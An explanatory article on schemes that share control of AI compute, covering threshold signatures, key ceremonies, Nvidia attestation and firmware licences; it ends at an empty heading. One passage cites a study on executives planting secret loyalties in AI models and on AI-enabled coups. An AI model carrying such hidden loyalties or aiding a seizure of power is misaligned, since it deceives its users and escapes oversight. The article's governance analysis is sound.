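# Distributed control of AI compute to prevent unilateral use

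## What it means to share control of AI compute

Distributed control of AI compute is any arrangement under which no single person, company or government can run the largest AI workloads alone. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Some proposals would build chips that work only while they hold a permit signed by several governments. Others would encrypt an AI model so that several parties have to unlock it together, or would put the machines in data centres that several states own jointly. Most of these arrangements have not been built. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and found no prototype of a lock that several parties must open before a training run can start. The evidence therefore comes largely from designs, from the components such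 a lock would need, and from older joint ventures in fields such as uranium enrichment and satellite communication.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

Most current AI models are neural networks. Each has at its core a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using vast amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, or many copies of it at once.

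Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. They measure the size of a job in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). AI accelerators are chips that specialise in performing huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI hardware. The American company Nvidia designed about half. Its H100 cost about $34,000 at release in 2022. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading chips.

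The largest training run in Epoch AI's records took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4 model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to do the same work. Newer runs may well be larger, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

A developer can't make up for a shortage of chips simply by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a training run longer than about nine months stops making economic sense. Nine months is roughly 24 million seconds, so to finish in that time, a job of Grok 4's size needs a machine that sustains about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The Nvidia A100, the chip that probably trained GPT-4, performs around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The job would therefore need about 70,000 A100s working at full speed with no faults or waiting, which real machines never achieve.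 xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a faster chip.

Those chips also have to sit close together, because they exchange data constantly and distance slows them down. A group of chips that operates as one system is called a cluster. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 accelerators, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the largest site in November 2026, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. One site can serve many customers and many jobs, so its size gives only an upper limit on the size of any training run inside it. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, though Epoch AI expects,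 without much confidence, that single-site training will remain the norm until about the end of 2027.

This bulk makes hardware attractive as a point of control. As Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, people can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects whose supply chain depends on very few companies, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, or about a third of all the AI compute in the country.

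Regulators pay most attention to training runs, which use a modest share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports from published figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, most of the R&D share went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. A rule that covers only final training runs would not apply to most of a laboratory's compute, and it would not stop someone who already has a capable model from running a million copies of it.

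### How a digital signature works

Nearly all schemes for sharing permission to compute depend on digital signatures, which let a machine check that a particular party approved a particular message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have and that a manufacturer can build into a chip. Software combines the message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature was made from that message with the matching private key.

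A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such methods, shows how signing works. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message is 4. To sign the message, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anybody can check it by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If a forger changes the message to 5 but keeps the same signature, the check fails.

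With numbers this small, the forger could see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and there is no known practical way to factor those on ordinary computers. Quantum computers may change that, and Ansari lists them among the long-term threats to chips that depend on signed licences.

An AI chip could require a signed operating licence, a time-limited permission without which it stops or slows down. To prevent an attacker from reusing an old licence, some designs have the chip generate a fresh random number that each new licence must contain. Control of the chip can then be shared by dividing the power to sign licences. The chip might require separate signatures from several keyholders, or a threshold signature, which is a single signature that can be produced only if enough of them (say, three out of five) take part. Either way,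 a valid signature proves only that somebody used the right keys, not that the keyholders were willing.

### Three people who might act alone

Use of compute is unilateral when one person, or one chain of command, can start or continue a frontier-scale job and no independent party can withhold consent. A frontier-scale job is as large as those that produce the most capable models at the time. Independence matters because the person acting unilaterally could be the head of an AI company, a head of government, or an insider with access to the systems.

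*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that seizing a state has so far required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems could do their work, a head of government who controlled the systems would need far fewer willing people, and this safeguard would weaken. A head of government can also lawfully gain access to compute that belongs to others, since a state can give orders to the companies on its territory.

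The head of an AI company has less force available but more direct access to the machines. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how people might sabotage or subvert AI models, warns that a sudden jump in capabilities could strongly tempt executives to plant secret loyalties, hidden dispositions that make a model serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's. The study cites Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as precedents. These corporate frauds support the claim that unaccountable executives deceive people, but they provide little evidence about whether any executive would seek political power.

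Insiders lack that authority and risk prosecution under espionage laws if caught. But they know the internal systems, including the gaps in monitoring, and a foreign intelligence service may recruit them. *AI Integrity* rates the insider threat as moderately likely.

A safeguard that stops one of these people may be useless against another. Suppose a company requires two senior engineers to approve every large job. A rogue engineer now needs an accomplice, but the chief executive can replace both engineers with people who will approve the job. Two approvers who answer to the same boss therefore constrain that boss no more than one would. To bind the chief executive, at least one required approver must be outside the company, perhaps at a regulator or a rival. But a government can pressure a regulator and every company within its borders, so binding a head of government requires an approver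 in another country.

### Permission, weights and machines

The most direct way to share control of compute is to share the permission to use it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed multiparty control of risky training runs as a policy option, under which a run would start only once all the required parties had signed. Such a scheme governs only chips that contain the lock, so it doesn't cover older chips without one. A remote lock also doesn't share control if a single government holds the only key, because that government then has unilateral power to disable everyone's chips. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason, and notes that proposals to spread the authority over several jurisdictions exist only as concepts.

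Sharing control of the weights protects a model that already exists. The developer would store the weights in encrypted form, and several parties would have to cooperate to decrypt them. A thief acting alone could not use a copy of the file. However, someone with a large cluster could still train a new model from scratch. The weights must also be decrypted while the model runs. Designers hope to confine the decrypted weights to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

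The machines can have several owners or be located in several countries. Something similar has already happened unintentionally, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, so executives at either laboratory depend on their provider. But the provider has no duty to approve each job, and Google and Meta own very large fleets of hardware themselves. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Deliberate joint ownership would add voting rules and a shared board, but its weakness is that each data center would still be in some country's territory.

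### Preventing and detecting

Ansari sorts the 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, which shows what chips are doing; verification, which tests whether a claim of compliance is true; and enforcement, which blocks a violation or penalises it afterwards. For shared control, the important distinction is between measures that make an action impossible without others' consent and measures that reveal it once it has begun. A multi-signature lock is the first kind, although Ansari classes it as verification, while power meters and inspections are the second.

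Detection is much further along than prevention. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in tests across ten kinds of model. Researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and electricity readings alone are not enough to distinguish a training run from a climate simulation. Even perfect detection helps only if somebody can respond before the harm is done. A training run that lasts for months leaves time to respond, but a person who loads a finished model onto a cluster may leave almost none. This is the main argument for prevention, despite its higher cost.

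### Four questions for comparing the schemes

The scheme may split permission, weights, machines or some combination of these, and that choice determines which of the gaps above remain open.

Checking whether any person or company can still act alone usually reveals more about whether control is shared than counting the keyholders does. A scheme with a dozen keyholders may still leave one engineer able to replace the software that checks their signatures, or one company able to build chips without the check.

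Ansari provides a usable four-step scale for the maturity of such schemes. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that engineering work remains but no basic research is needed. "Requires R&D" covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to being built. Multiparty control of training runs is speculative on this scale. A scheme that combines parts from different steps is only as mature as its least mature necessary part.

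Ansari grades attackers in three tiers, from companies dodging the rules, through well-funded groups outside government, to states with laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits. Rewiring thousands of chips one at a time is so slow that it is implausible even for a state, so Ansari worries more about a state that plants a flaw at the factory. These tiers concern attacks on hardware, but a state can also change the law, arrest a keyholder's staff or send soldiers into the data centre. A shared-control scheme that survives every laboratory attack may still fail against these measures.

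## A training run that starts only when several parties sign

The idea of sharing control over when an AI system runs dates back at least to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which called for research on "shareable execution control". This gives each stakeholder control over some part of a system's operation. The paper's simplest example was a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. Critch and Krueger also imagined two institutes, Alpha and Beta. If Alpha worried about the risks Beta might take with a new technology, Alpha could offer Beta some control over its own use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's use.

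Critch and Krueger also warned that stakeholders who disagreed about whether a system was working properly might shut it down so often that it became useless. They wanted access to the shutdown mechanism to be revocable because, if society came to depend on the system, anyone who gained access could threaten to shut it down. They left open whether stopping a system should require unanimous agreement or a single stakeholder's order.

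Four years later, Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to chips. They proposed a lock that opens only once every required party has signed. Digital votes and vetoes would divide control of the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and inference jobs, much as permissive action links on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. Within one country, the signers might include regulators and independent auditors. Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

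They also gave the main argument against it. Although a shared switch takes power from anyone who wants to act alone, it gives great power to everyone who can veto a technical advance. In other fields, well-intentioned vetoes have blocked progress, sometimes towards the goals they were meant to serve.

By April 2026 the proposal had advanced little. Ansari, who rates it speculative, listed four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond in time, who should choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. That rating is fair for the system as a whole, but the cryptography is far more mature than the other parts.

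### Splitting the key

The standard way to divide a private key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to use it. A dealer draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 5. After one, two and three steps, the line's heights are 12, 17 and 22. The dealer divides each height by 11 and keeps only the remainders, which are 1, 6 and 0. Each keyholder gets one of these remainders as a share.

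Two points determine a line, so keyholders 1 and 2 can work out its starting value, which is the key. Twice the first share minus the second is 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which wraps round to 7. Keyholder 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because exactly one line connects that share to each of the eleven possible keys. If the rule requires three keyholders, the dealer uses a parabola, and a 6-of-9 rule needs a curve that takes six points to determine.

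The dealer in this example knows the key and could sign alone. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each keyholder secretly picks a line and tells each of the others the line's height at that keyholder's position. Suppose the three lines start at 2, 4 and 1 and have slopes of 3, 1 and 1. At keyholder 1's position their heights are 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 12, or 1 modulo 11. This is the same share as before, because the three lines add up to a line that starts at 7 and has a slope of 5, but now nobody has known that the key is 7. In practice the keyholders also publish values that expose anyone who sends inconsistent numbers.

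### Signing without putting the key back together

If the keyholders combined their shares each time they signed, the computer combining them would hold the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this. The toy example continues with Schnorr signing, in which the public key is calculated by raising 2 to the power of the private key. Here 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so the public key is 13. The keyholders can calculate this without knowing the 7 by publishing 2², 2⁴ and 2¹, which multiply to 128.

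To sign a message, keyholders 1 and 2 each pick a one-time secret number, here 3 and 6, and publish 2 raised to that power. The results are 8 and 64, and 64 leaves a remainder of 18. Multiplying 8 by 18 gives 144, which leaves a remainder of 6, the first half of the signature. Both keyholders then feed this 6, the message and the public key into a public scrambling function, which returns a number that nobody can choose in advance, in this example 3.

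Each keyholder multiplies their share by this 3 and by its weight in the recovery formula above (2 for keyholder 1 and −1 for keyholder 2), then adds their one-time secret. Keyholder 1 gets 1 × 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. Keyholder 2 gets 6 × 3 × (−1) + 6 = −12, which wraps round to 10. The sum is 19, which wraps round to 8. The keyholders have now produced the complete signature, the pair 6 and 8, without showing each other their shares.

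To check the signature, a chip calculates 2⁸, which is 256, and divides it by 23, leaving a remainder of 3. It then does the same with 6 × 13³, which is 13,182. The remainder is also 3, so the signature is valid. The chip would do the same calculation if one person had signed with the whole key, so it needs only one public key and one ordinary checking circuit, however many keyholders there are.

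FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr signing that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, works broadly in this way. It needs two rounds of messages, and each signer contributes two one-time numbers. The second number prevents an attacker from forging a signature by combining replies from many simultaneous signing sessions. ECDSA, a widely used alternative to Schnorr signing, is harder to split among signers. Its formula divides by the one-time number, so the signers' contributions don't simply add up, and threshold versions need extra steps to multiply secret numbers together.

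A patient thief could still steal one share this year and another next year, then combine them. Share refresh prevents this by changing the shares without changing the key. The keyholders jointly create a random line that starts at zero, for example with a slope of 4, and add its heights to their shares. The shares 1, 6 and 0 become 5, 3 and 1. The key is still 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, but a thief with keyholder 1's old share and keyholder 2's new one gets 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, or 10, which is the wrong key. The public key also stays the same, so no chip needs an update. Related methods can pass the key to new keyholders or change the threshold. All of these methods rely on people deleting their old shares, because enough former keyholders who kept theirs could still sign together.

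*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a threshold signature doesn't identify its signers. After a disastrous run, nobody could tell from the signature alone which governments or auditors had approved it. If accountability matters more than a simple chip, each keyholder can sign separately, but the chip must then store and check several public keys.

The calculations for a threshold signature add little delay, far less than people would take to decide whether to sign. İşler and colleagues used threshold signatures in a system that lets participants prove they helped to train a shared model, and the whole system added 0.97 seconds to each round of training.

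### Where standardisation stands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards are used worldwide, has not yet standardised threshold signing. In January 2026 it invited cryptographers to submit schemes for public scrutiny. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) want signatures that existing software can check like ordinary ones. Submitters must prove that their scheme stays secure when some participants actively cheat, and must discuss ways to recover from the gradual theft of key shares, which share refresh addresses.

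By October 2026 teams had presented plans in three rounds, and NIST listed 60 of them, including FROST and several versions of threshold ECDSA. Full submissions, with working code and measurements, come next. These were originally due on 19 October, but NIST later said it would confirm the dates only after the third round of talks. It expects to publish a first report in about 2027, which may inform later recommendations but will not be a standard. NIST still lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a 2022 draft.

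Quantum computers could break several of NIST's signature standards, including RSA, ECDSA and the Schnorr-type EdDSA, and NIST plans to disallow their standalone use by 2035. Software can switch to another signature method, but owners cannot change a signature check built permanently into a chip's circuits. At least three teams have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, a newer NIST standard designed to resist quantum attack.

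### How many of nine?

If the threshold is too low, an attacker can gather enough keys to start a run, but if it is too high, a few refusals can block a run that most keyholders support.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each of nine keyholders. There are 126 ways to pick five keyholders out of nine, so the chance that the attacker compromises exactly five is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.083%. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 0.09%. The same method gives the chance that refusals block a request. If six signatures are needed, four refusals block it, because only five keyholders remain. The table assumes that each keyholder also has an independent 10% chance of refusing any given request.

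| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that refusals block a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

The 10% figures are arbitrary, but they illustrate the trade-off. Requiring six signatures instead of five makes a breach about 14 times less likely and a blockage about nine times more likely. Unanimity, which Sastry and colleagues described, makes stealing all the keys almost impossible but blocks most requests. Although the 6-of-9 rule rarely blocks any single request, the chance that it blocks at least one of a hundred separate requests is about 57%. A keyholder who is ill, offline or slow also counts as a refusal, unless the rules provide for a substitute.

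These figures hold only if the keyholders are independent. Suppose the nine keyholders come from three countries, three from each, and that anyone who compromises one also gets the other two from that country. An attacker then needs to compromise two of the three countries, whether the rule requires five signatures or six. If each country has a 10% chance of being compromised, the risk of a breach is 2.8%, more than 400 times the figure for 6-of-9 in the table. Refusals are correlated in the same way if keyholders from one country follow a common instruction.

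Shared equipment can do even more damage. If all nine keyholders use the same signing software and there is a 1% chance that someone has planted a flaw in it, the risk of a breach is at least 1% under every rule in the table, including unanimity, and adding more keyholders with the same software does not lower that minimum.

### The internet's root key

The internet has relied on a key under shared control since 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers detect forged answers. Those signatures form a chain back to a single root key. The nonprofit ICANN manages this key through IANA, its function for managing the top of the system, and the company Verisign maintains the list of top-level domains that the key protects.

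ICANN staff can't use the root key alone. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), they need three of seven "crypto officers", who must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its operating affiliate PTI or Verisign. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains that the officers come from the DNS technical community so that the wider internet community will trust the system. Each officer travels to a secure site and brings the key to a safe-deposit box, which holds credentials for the device that stores the root key. A separate group of outsiders can help decrypt backups after a disaster, according to ICANNWiki's *Trusted Community Representative*.

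The ceremonies normally take place four times a year and last three or four hours. More than three officers are invited to each one in case of travel problems, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the exact set of public keys to be signed, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). After the August 2026 ceremony, IANA published the annotated script, computer logs and footage from three cameras in *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

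By the arithmetic of the previous example, a 3-of-7 rule puts availability well ahead of security. If each officer has a 10% chance of being absent and a 10% chance of being compromised, absences would block a ceremony about 0.02% of the time, while an attacker would compromise enough officers about 2.6% of the time. The attacker would still have to get into the building and past everyone watching.

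Each device holds the whole root key and the officers control access to it, so the arrangement is not a threshold signature. In 2008 the US government published a diagram of an alternative, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have held a share of the key. The current devices are at two sites, in California and Virginia, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), so officers from other countries control access to a key that is kept in the United States.

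The ceremony is good evidence that independent people will turn up reliably for years to operate a shared key, but much weaker evidence that they could make difficult decisions. The officers confirm that everyone has followed a public procedure, and the request contains nothing secret. Keyholders for an AI training run would have to judge whether it was dangerous, possibly within days, and the developer might not want to tell them much about it.

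### Five keys in one company, and a false screen

Cryptocurrency is a harsher test of threshold cryptography, because the keys protect large sums of money and attackers have a strong reason to look for weaknesses. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchain developers were among the first to adopt threshold cryptography widely, but that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt the blockchain field's ideas about decentralised governance.

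In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million from Ronin, a network built for players of the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals required five of nine keys, the same rule as in the first row of the table. But the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys and could still use a fifth under a temporary arrangement that nobody had cancelled. By breaking into that one company, the thieves got all five keys they needed.

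The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from a wallet that required several people to sign. The attackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys because they had tampered with the software that displayed transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer but approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring more signatures would not have helped if every signer had relied on the same display.

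The FBI attributed both thefts to hackers working for North Korea, so states already attack systems of this kind. Ronin's weakness is fairly simple to fix in principle, by tracking who actually controls each key and cancelling old permissions. The problem at Bybit is harder to solve for AI. Each keyholder would need to check the request with separately built software, and the request would have to describe the job in terms a person could understand.

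If the keyholders sign the exact code and data for a training run, engineers will need new signatures whenever they fix a bug or adjust the run, which may happen many times over several months. If the keyholders sign something broader, such as permission to use 50,000 chips for 30 days, the developer can change the job after approval. A workable request probably lies between the two, perhaps with limits on total compute and a list of permitted changes, but nobody has built a system that would test this.

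Developers also have reasons to keep details of their runs from the keyholders, who might include a rival or a foreign government. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a run, for example that it stays below a certain size, without revealing anything else. Such proofs currently take too much computation to cover an entire training run, according to Shavit, whose work Ansari reviews. Shavit suggests that the two sides run their checks on a neutral cluster they both trust. Keyholders could use a similar cluster to inspect a developer's code before they sign, if they could agree on who should build and guard it.

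## Today's Nvidia chips and licences enforced by firmware

Requiring signatures from nine keyholders has no effect unless the chips refuse to work without them. No AI accelerator on general sale is known to do this, but Nvidia's data-centre chips check a signature each time they start and can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. Nvidia built these features to protect its customers' data. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes reusing them to enforce operating licences. Chip owners would install an update to the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

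### How a chip proves what it is running

The H100's checks rely on a hardware root of trust, a small part of the chip that nobody is supposed to be able to alter after manufacture. Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into the chip at the factory. Each time the chip powers up, it checks the firmware's signature and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, a procedure called secure boot. The hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

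Attestation lets someone check the result remotely. The chip signs a report on its hardware and firmware with a private key that never leaves the chip. Nvidia's online service checks the signature, compares the report with a list of known good values, and examines evidence from the server's CPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the customer sends secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after these checks.

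Confidential computing builds on attestation. A cloud company can normally read the memory of the machines it rents out. In the H100's confidential mode, the customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment that covers both the CPU and the accelerator, which encrypt the data they send each other. The cloud company can still cut the power, but it should not be able to read or change the program or its data.

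Confidential mode protects the customer from the machine's owner but does not restrict the owner, who decides whether to turn it on and can run any job with it off. Keyholders could demand an attestation report before releasing something the developer needed, such as part of a decryption key. But a developer that already has its own chips, code and data needs nothing from them.

In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on current systems. Chip makers regard such attacks as out of scope, and Nertney and Mandakolathur had already listed "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode does not address. A cloud customer may accept that risk, since the cloud company would lose business if it attacked its own clients. The risk is more serious for a licensing scheme, because the licence is meant to restrain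 the person who has physical access to the chip.

### From one chip to a rack of 72

The H100's confidential mode can cover a server of eight chips, but data passing directly between them stays unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links too, for up to eight chips. Nvidia's white paper described both eight-chip modes in August 2025, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI accelerators did not yet support jobs on several chips.

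The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a full rack. Its 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the links between them form a single protected domain, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Nvidia lists the rack as available, and Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month.

Confidential mode's protections slow the chips only slightly. When Nvidia ran a large language model on Blackwell Ultra chips, confidential mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. Those tests covered only inference, and the slowdown may differ for training, which moves data between chips in a different pattern.

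Scale is a bigger obstacle. A training run on 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,400 of these racks. Keyholders would have to check every rack and establish that all of them were working on the approved job. Even one rack is hard to check. A talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, described it as a challenge to attest dozens of processors and switches as one trusted system.

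Nvidia has also added a mode called Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI laboratory runs and verifies the machines itself and the company that supplies them cannot see inside. This protects the laboratory's model weights from theft, but also makes it harder for the supplier to notice what the laboratory's own executives are doing.

### A licence in firmware, step by step

Petrie's scheme would require chips to have a regulator's permission to run. The new firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the regulator signs a small licence file for each chip. The licence identifies the chip, carries a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use up in about 6.6 days.

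After secure boot, the chip goes through four steps:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any the chip has used before, grant a sensible allowance and carry a valid signature from the regulator.
2. If the chip finds no such licence, it reports an error, asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it first records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
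4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can collect the licence elsewhere and transfer it to the chip. Petrie therefore calls the scheme offline licensing, a term from earlier proposals. The chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off, because saving that allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot.

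The record of used licences needs similar protection. If an owner could restore an old copy of the memory, they could reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording each licence in tiny fuses on the chip, which can blow only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and each licence used one, 6.6-day licences would use them all in under two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and the chip could then keep working for up to 18 days after the keyholders stopped signing. Petrie's alternative, a fresh random number in each request, saves fuses but requires a new exchange with the regulator every time the chip starts.

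Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator ask for an attested report that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones. Even so, anyone who seized a licensed cluster could run it until its current licences ran out, which might be long enough to use a finished model in a coup.

An owner could try to reinstall the older firmware, which has no licence check. A counter that can only increase guards against this by making the chip reject any firmware version below a set number. Nvidia's description of the H100 mentions such protection, and Petrie infers that the chip has the essential features for offline licensing, though its spare secure memory is unknown. Owners of chips already in use would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests inducing them to do so through measures such as a legal requirement,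 or the loss of the warranty and less favourable treatment under export rules if they don't. Attestation would prove that an owner had complied.

Physical attacks remain possible, for instance on the signals the meter counts. The firmware could compare several clocks and cancel the allowance if their readings differed. Petrie aimed to make attacks too slow and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips, and left purpose-built tamper resistance to later hardware.

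In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment as little as a year. Two years later, Ansari still rated remotely disabling chips as requiring R&D. Petrie may have been right about the engineering, but the estimate depended on a manufacturer being willing to do the work.

### The 1% rule and Intel On Demand

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had proposed a milder penalty in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). According to Ansari, their version of offline licensing reduces a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance. For frontier training this is almost as severe as a full stop, because 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000, and a nine-month run would take 75 years. A small model might still run at a usable speed.

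The RAND report compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which Intel introduced in 2023 for some Xeon server processors. A customer could buy a processor with certain features switched off and pay later to unlock them. Intel then issued a signed activation file, which the processor checked before turning the features on. Intel On Demand shows that a large manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on signed permission, and that data centres can manage the licences.

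Intel On Demand is weaker evidence that such a lock would survive a determined attack. Customers were paying for extras, and the processor worked normally without them. An attacker would gain less from breaking that lock, which would save a fee, than from breaking a compute licence, which might give them the use of a cluster worth billions of dollars. On Demand also had only one signer, Intel, and involved no outside party with an interest in refusing to sign.

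### Who can rewrite the lock

Petrie recognised that anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences at will, and proposed requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. This part would be fairly easy, since the firmware can check a threshold signature like any other.

The volume of signing would be harder to manage. If each chip needs a new licence every 6.6 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 15,000 a day. Keyholders couldn't read them all, so they would have to automate signing, and an attacker could then target the software that signs for them. They might instead sign one list covering every chip in the cluster. Either way, they would be approving chip time rather than a particular job, because Petrie's meter counts cycles regardless of what the chip is computing.

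A more basic problem is that the licence check is firmware, and Nvidia alone controls the key that signs firmware. Even if six of nine governments had to sign every licence, Nvidia could release an update that skipped the check, and every chip would accept it. A thief with the key could do the same, as could a government that gave Nvidia orders. Petrie also mentions the risk of an employee slipping in a back door.

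Nvidia's history gives some reason for concern. In 2021 it limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming chip could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. In 2022 hackers stole code-signing certificates from the company, and criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. Those certificates were for Windows programs, not chip firmware, but firmware-enforced licences would require Nvidia to guard a far more valuable key.

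Sharing control properly would mean requiring the keyholders' signature on the chip's firmware as well as on its licences. Chips already sold cannot be securely changed to require this, because the factory fixed what their root of trust will accept. Nvidia could split its existing signing key into shares and distribute them, but it has held the whole key for years, and nobody could prove that it had kept no copy. New chips could start with a key that the keyholders generated together, so that no single party ever knew it.

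Keyholders who could block a malicious firmware update could also delay an urgent security fix. If they relied on the list of approved firmware in Nvidia's attestation service, the company could add an altered version to it. They could keep their own list instead, provided they could inspect the firmware on it.

### The dispute over the H20

Petrie expected manufacturers to see a commercial advantage in licensing, since it might let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, described the same incentive but cautioned that governments might need extremely high confidence before they relaxed any controls.

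Buyers may not want such chips either. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules on exports to China. The agency published no evidence of a backdoor, but it pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips.

Nvidia denied the allegation. In a later post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, said that the company's chips have no kill switches and argued that they shouldn't, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He considered the ability to remotely wipe a lost phone different because the phone's owner controls it.

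By that test, a compulsory firmware licence is much closer to a kill switch than to a phone setting. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing one, but Reber's security argument does not depend on that interest. A mechanism that can stop every chip is a valuable target for attackers. Making China one of several keyholders would answer part of Beijing's complaint, since Washington could no longer issue or refuse licences alone. But as long as only an American company signed the firmware, China would have good reason to doubt that its vote counted.

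### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

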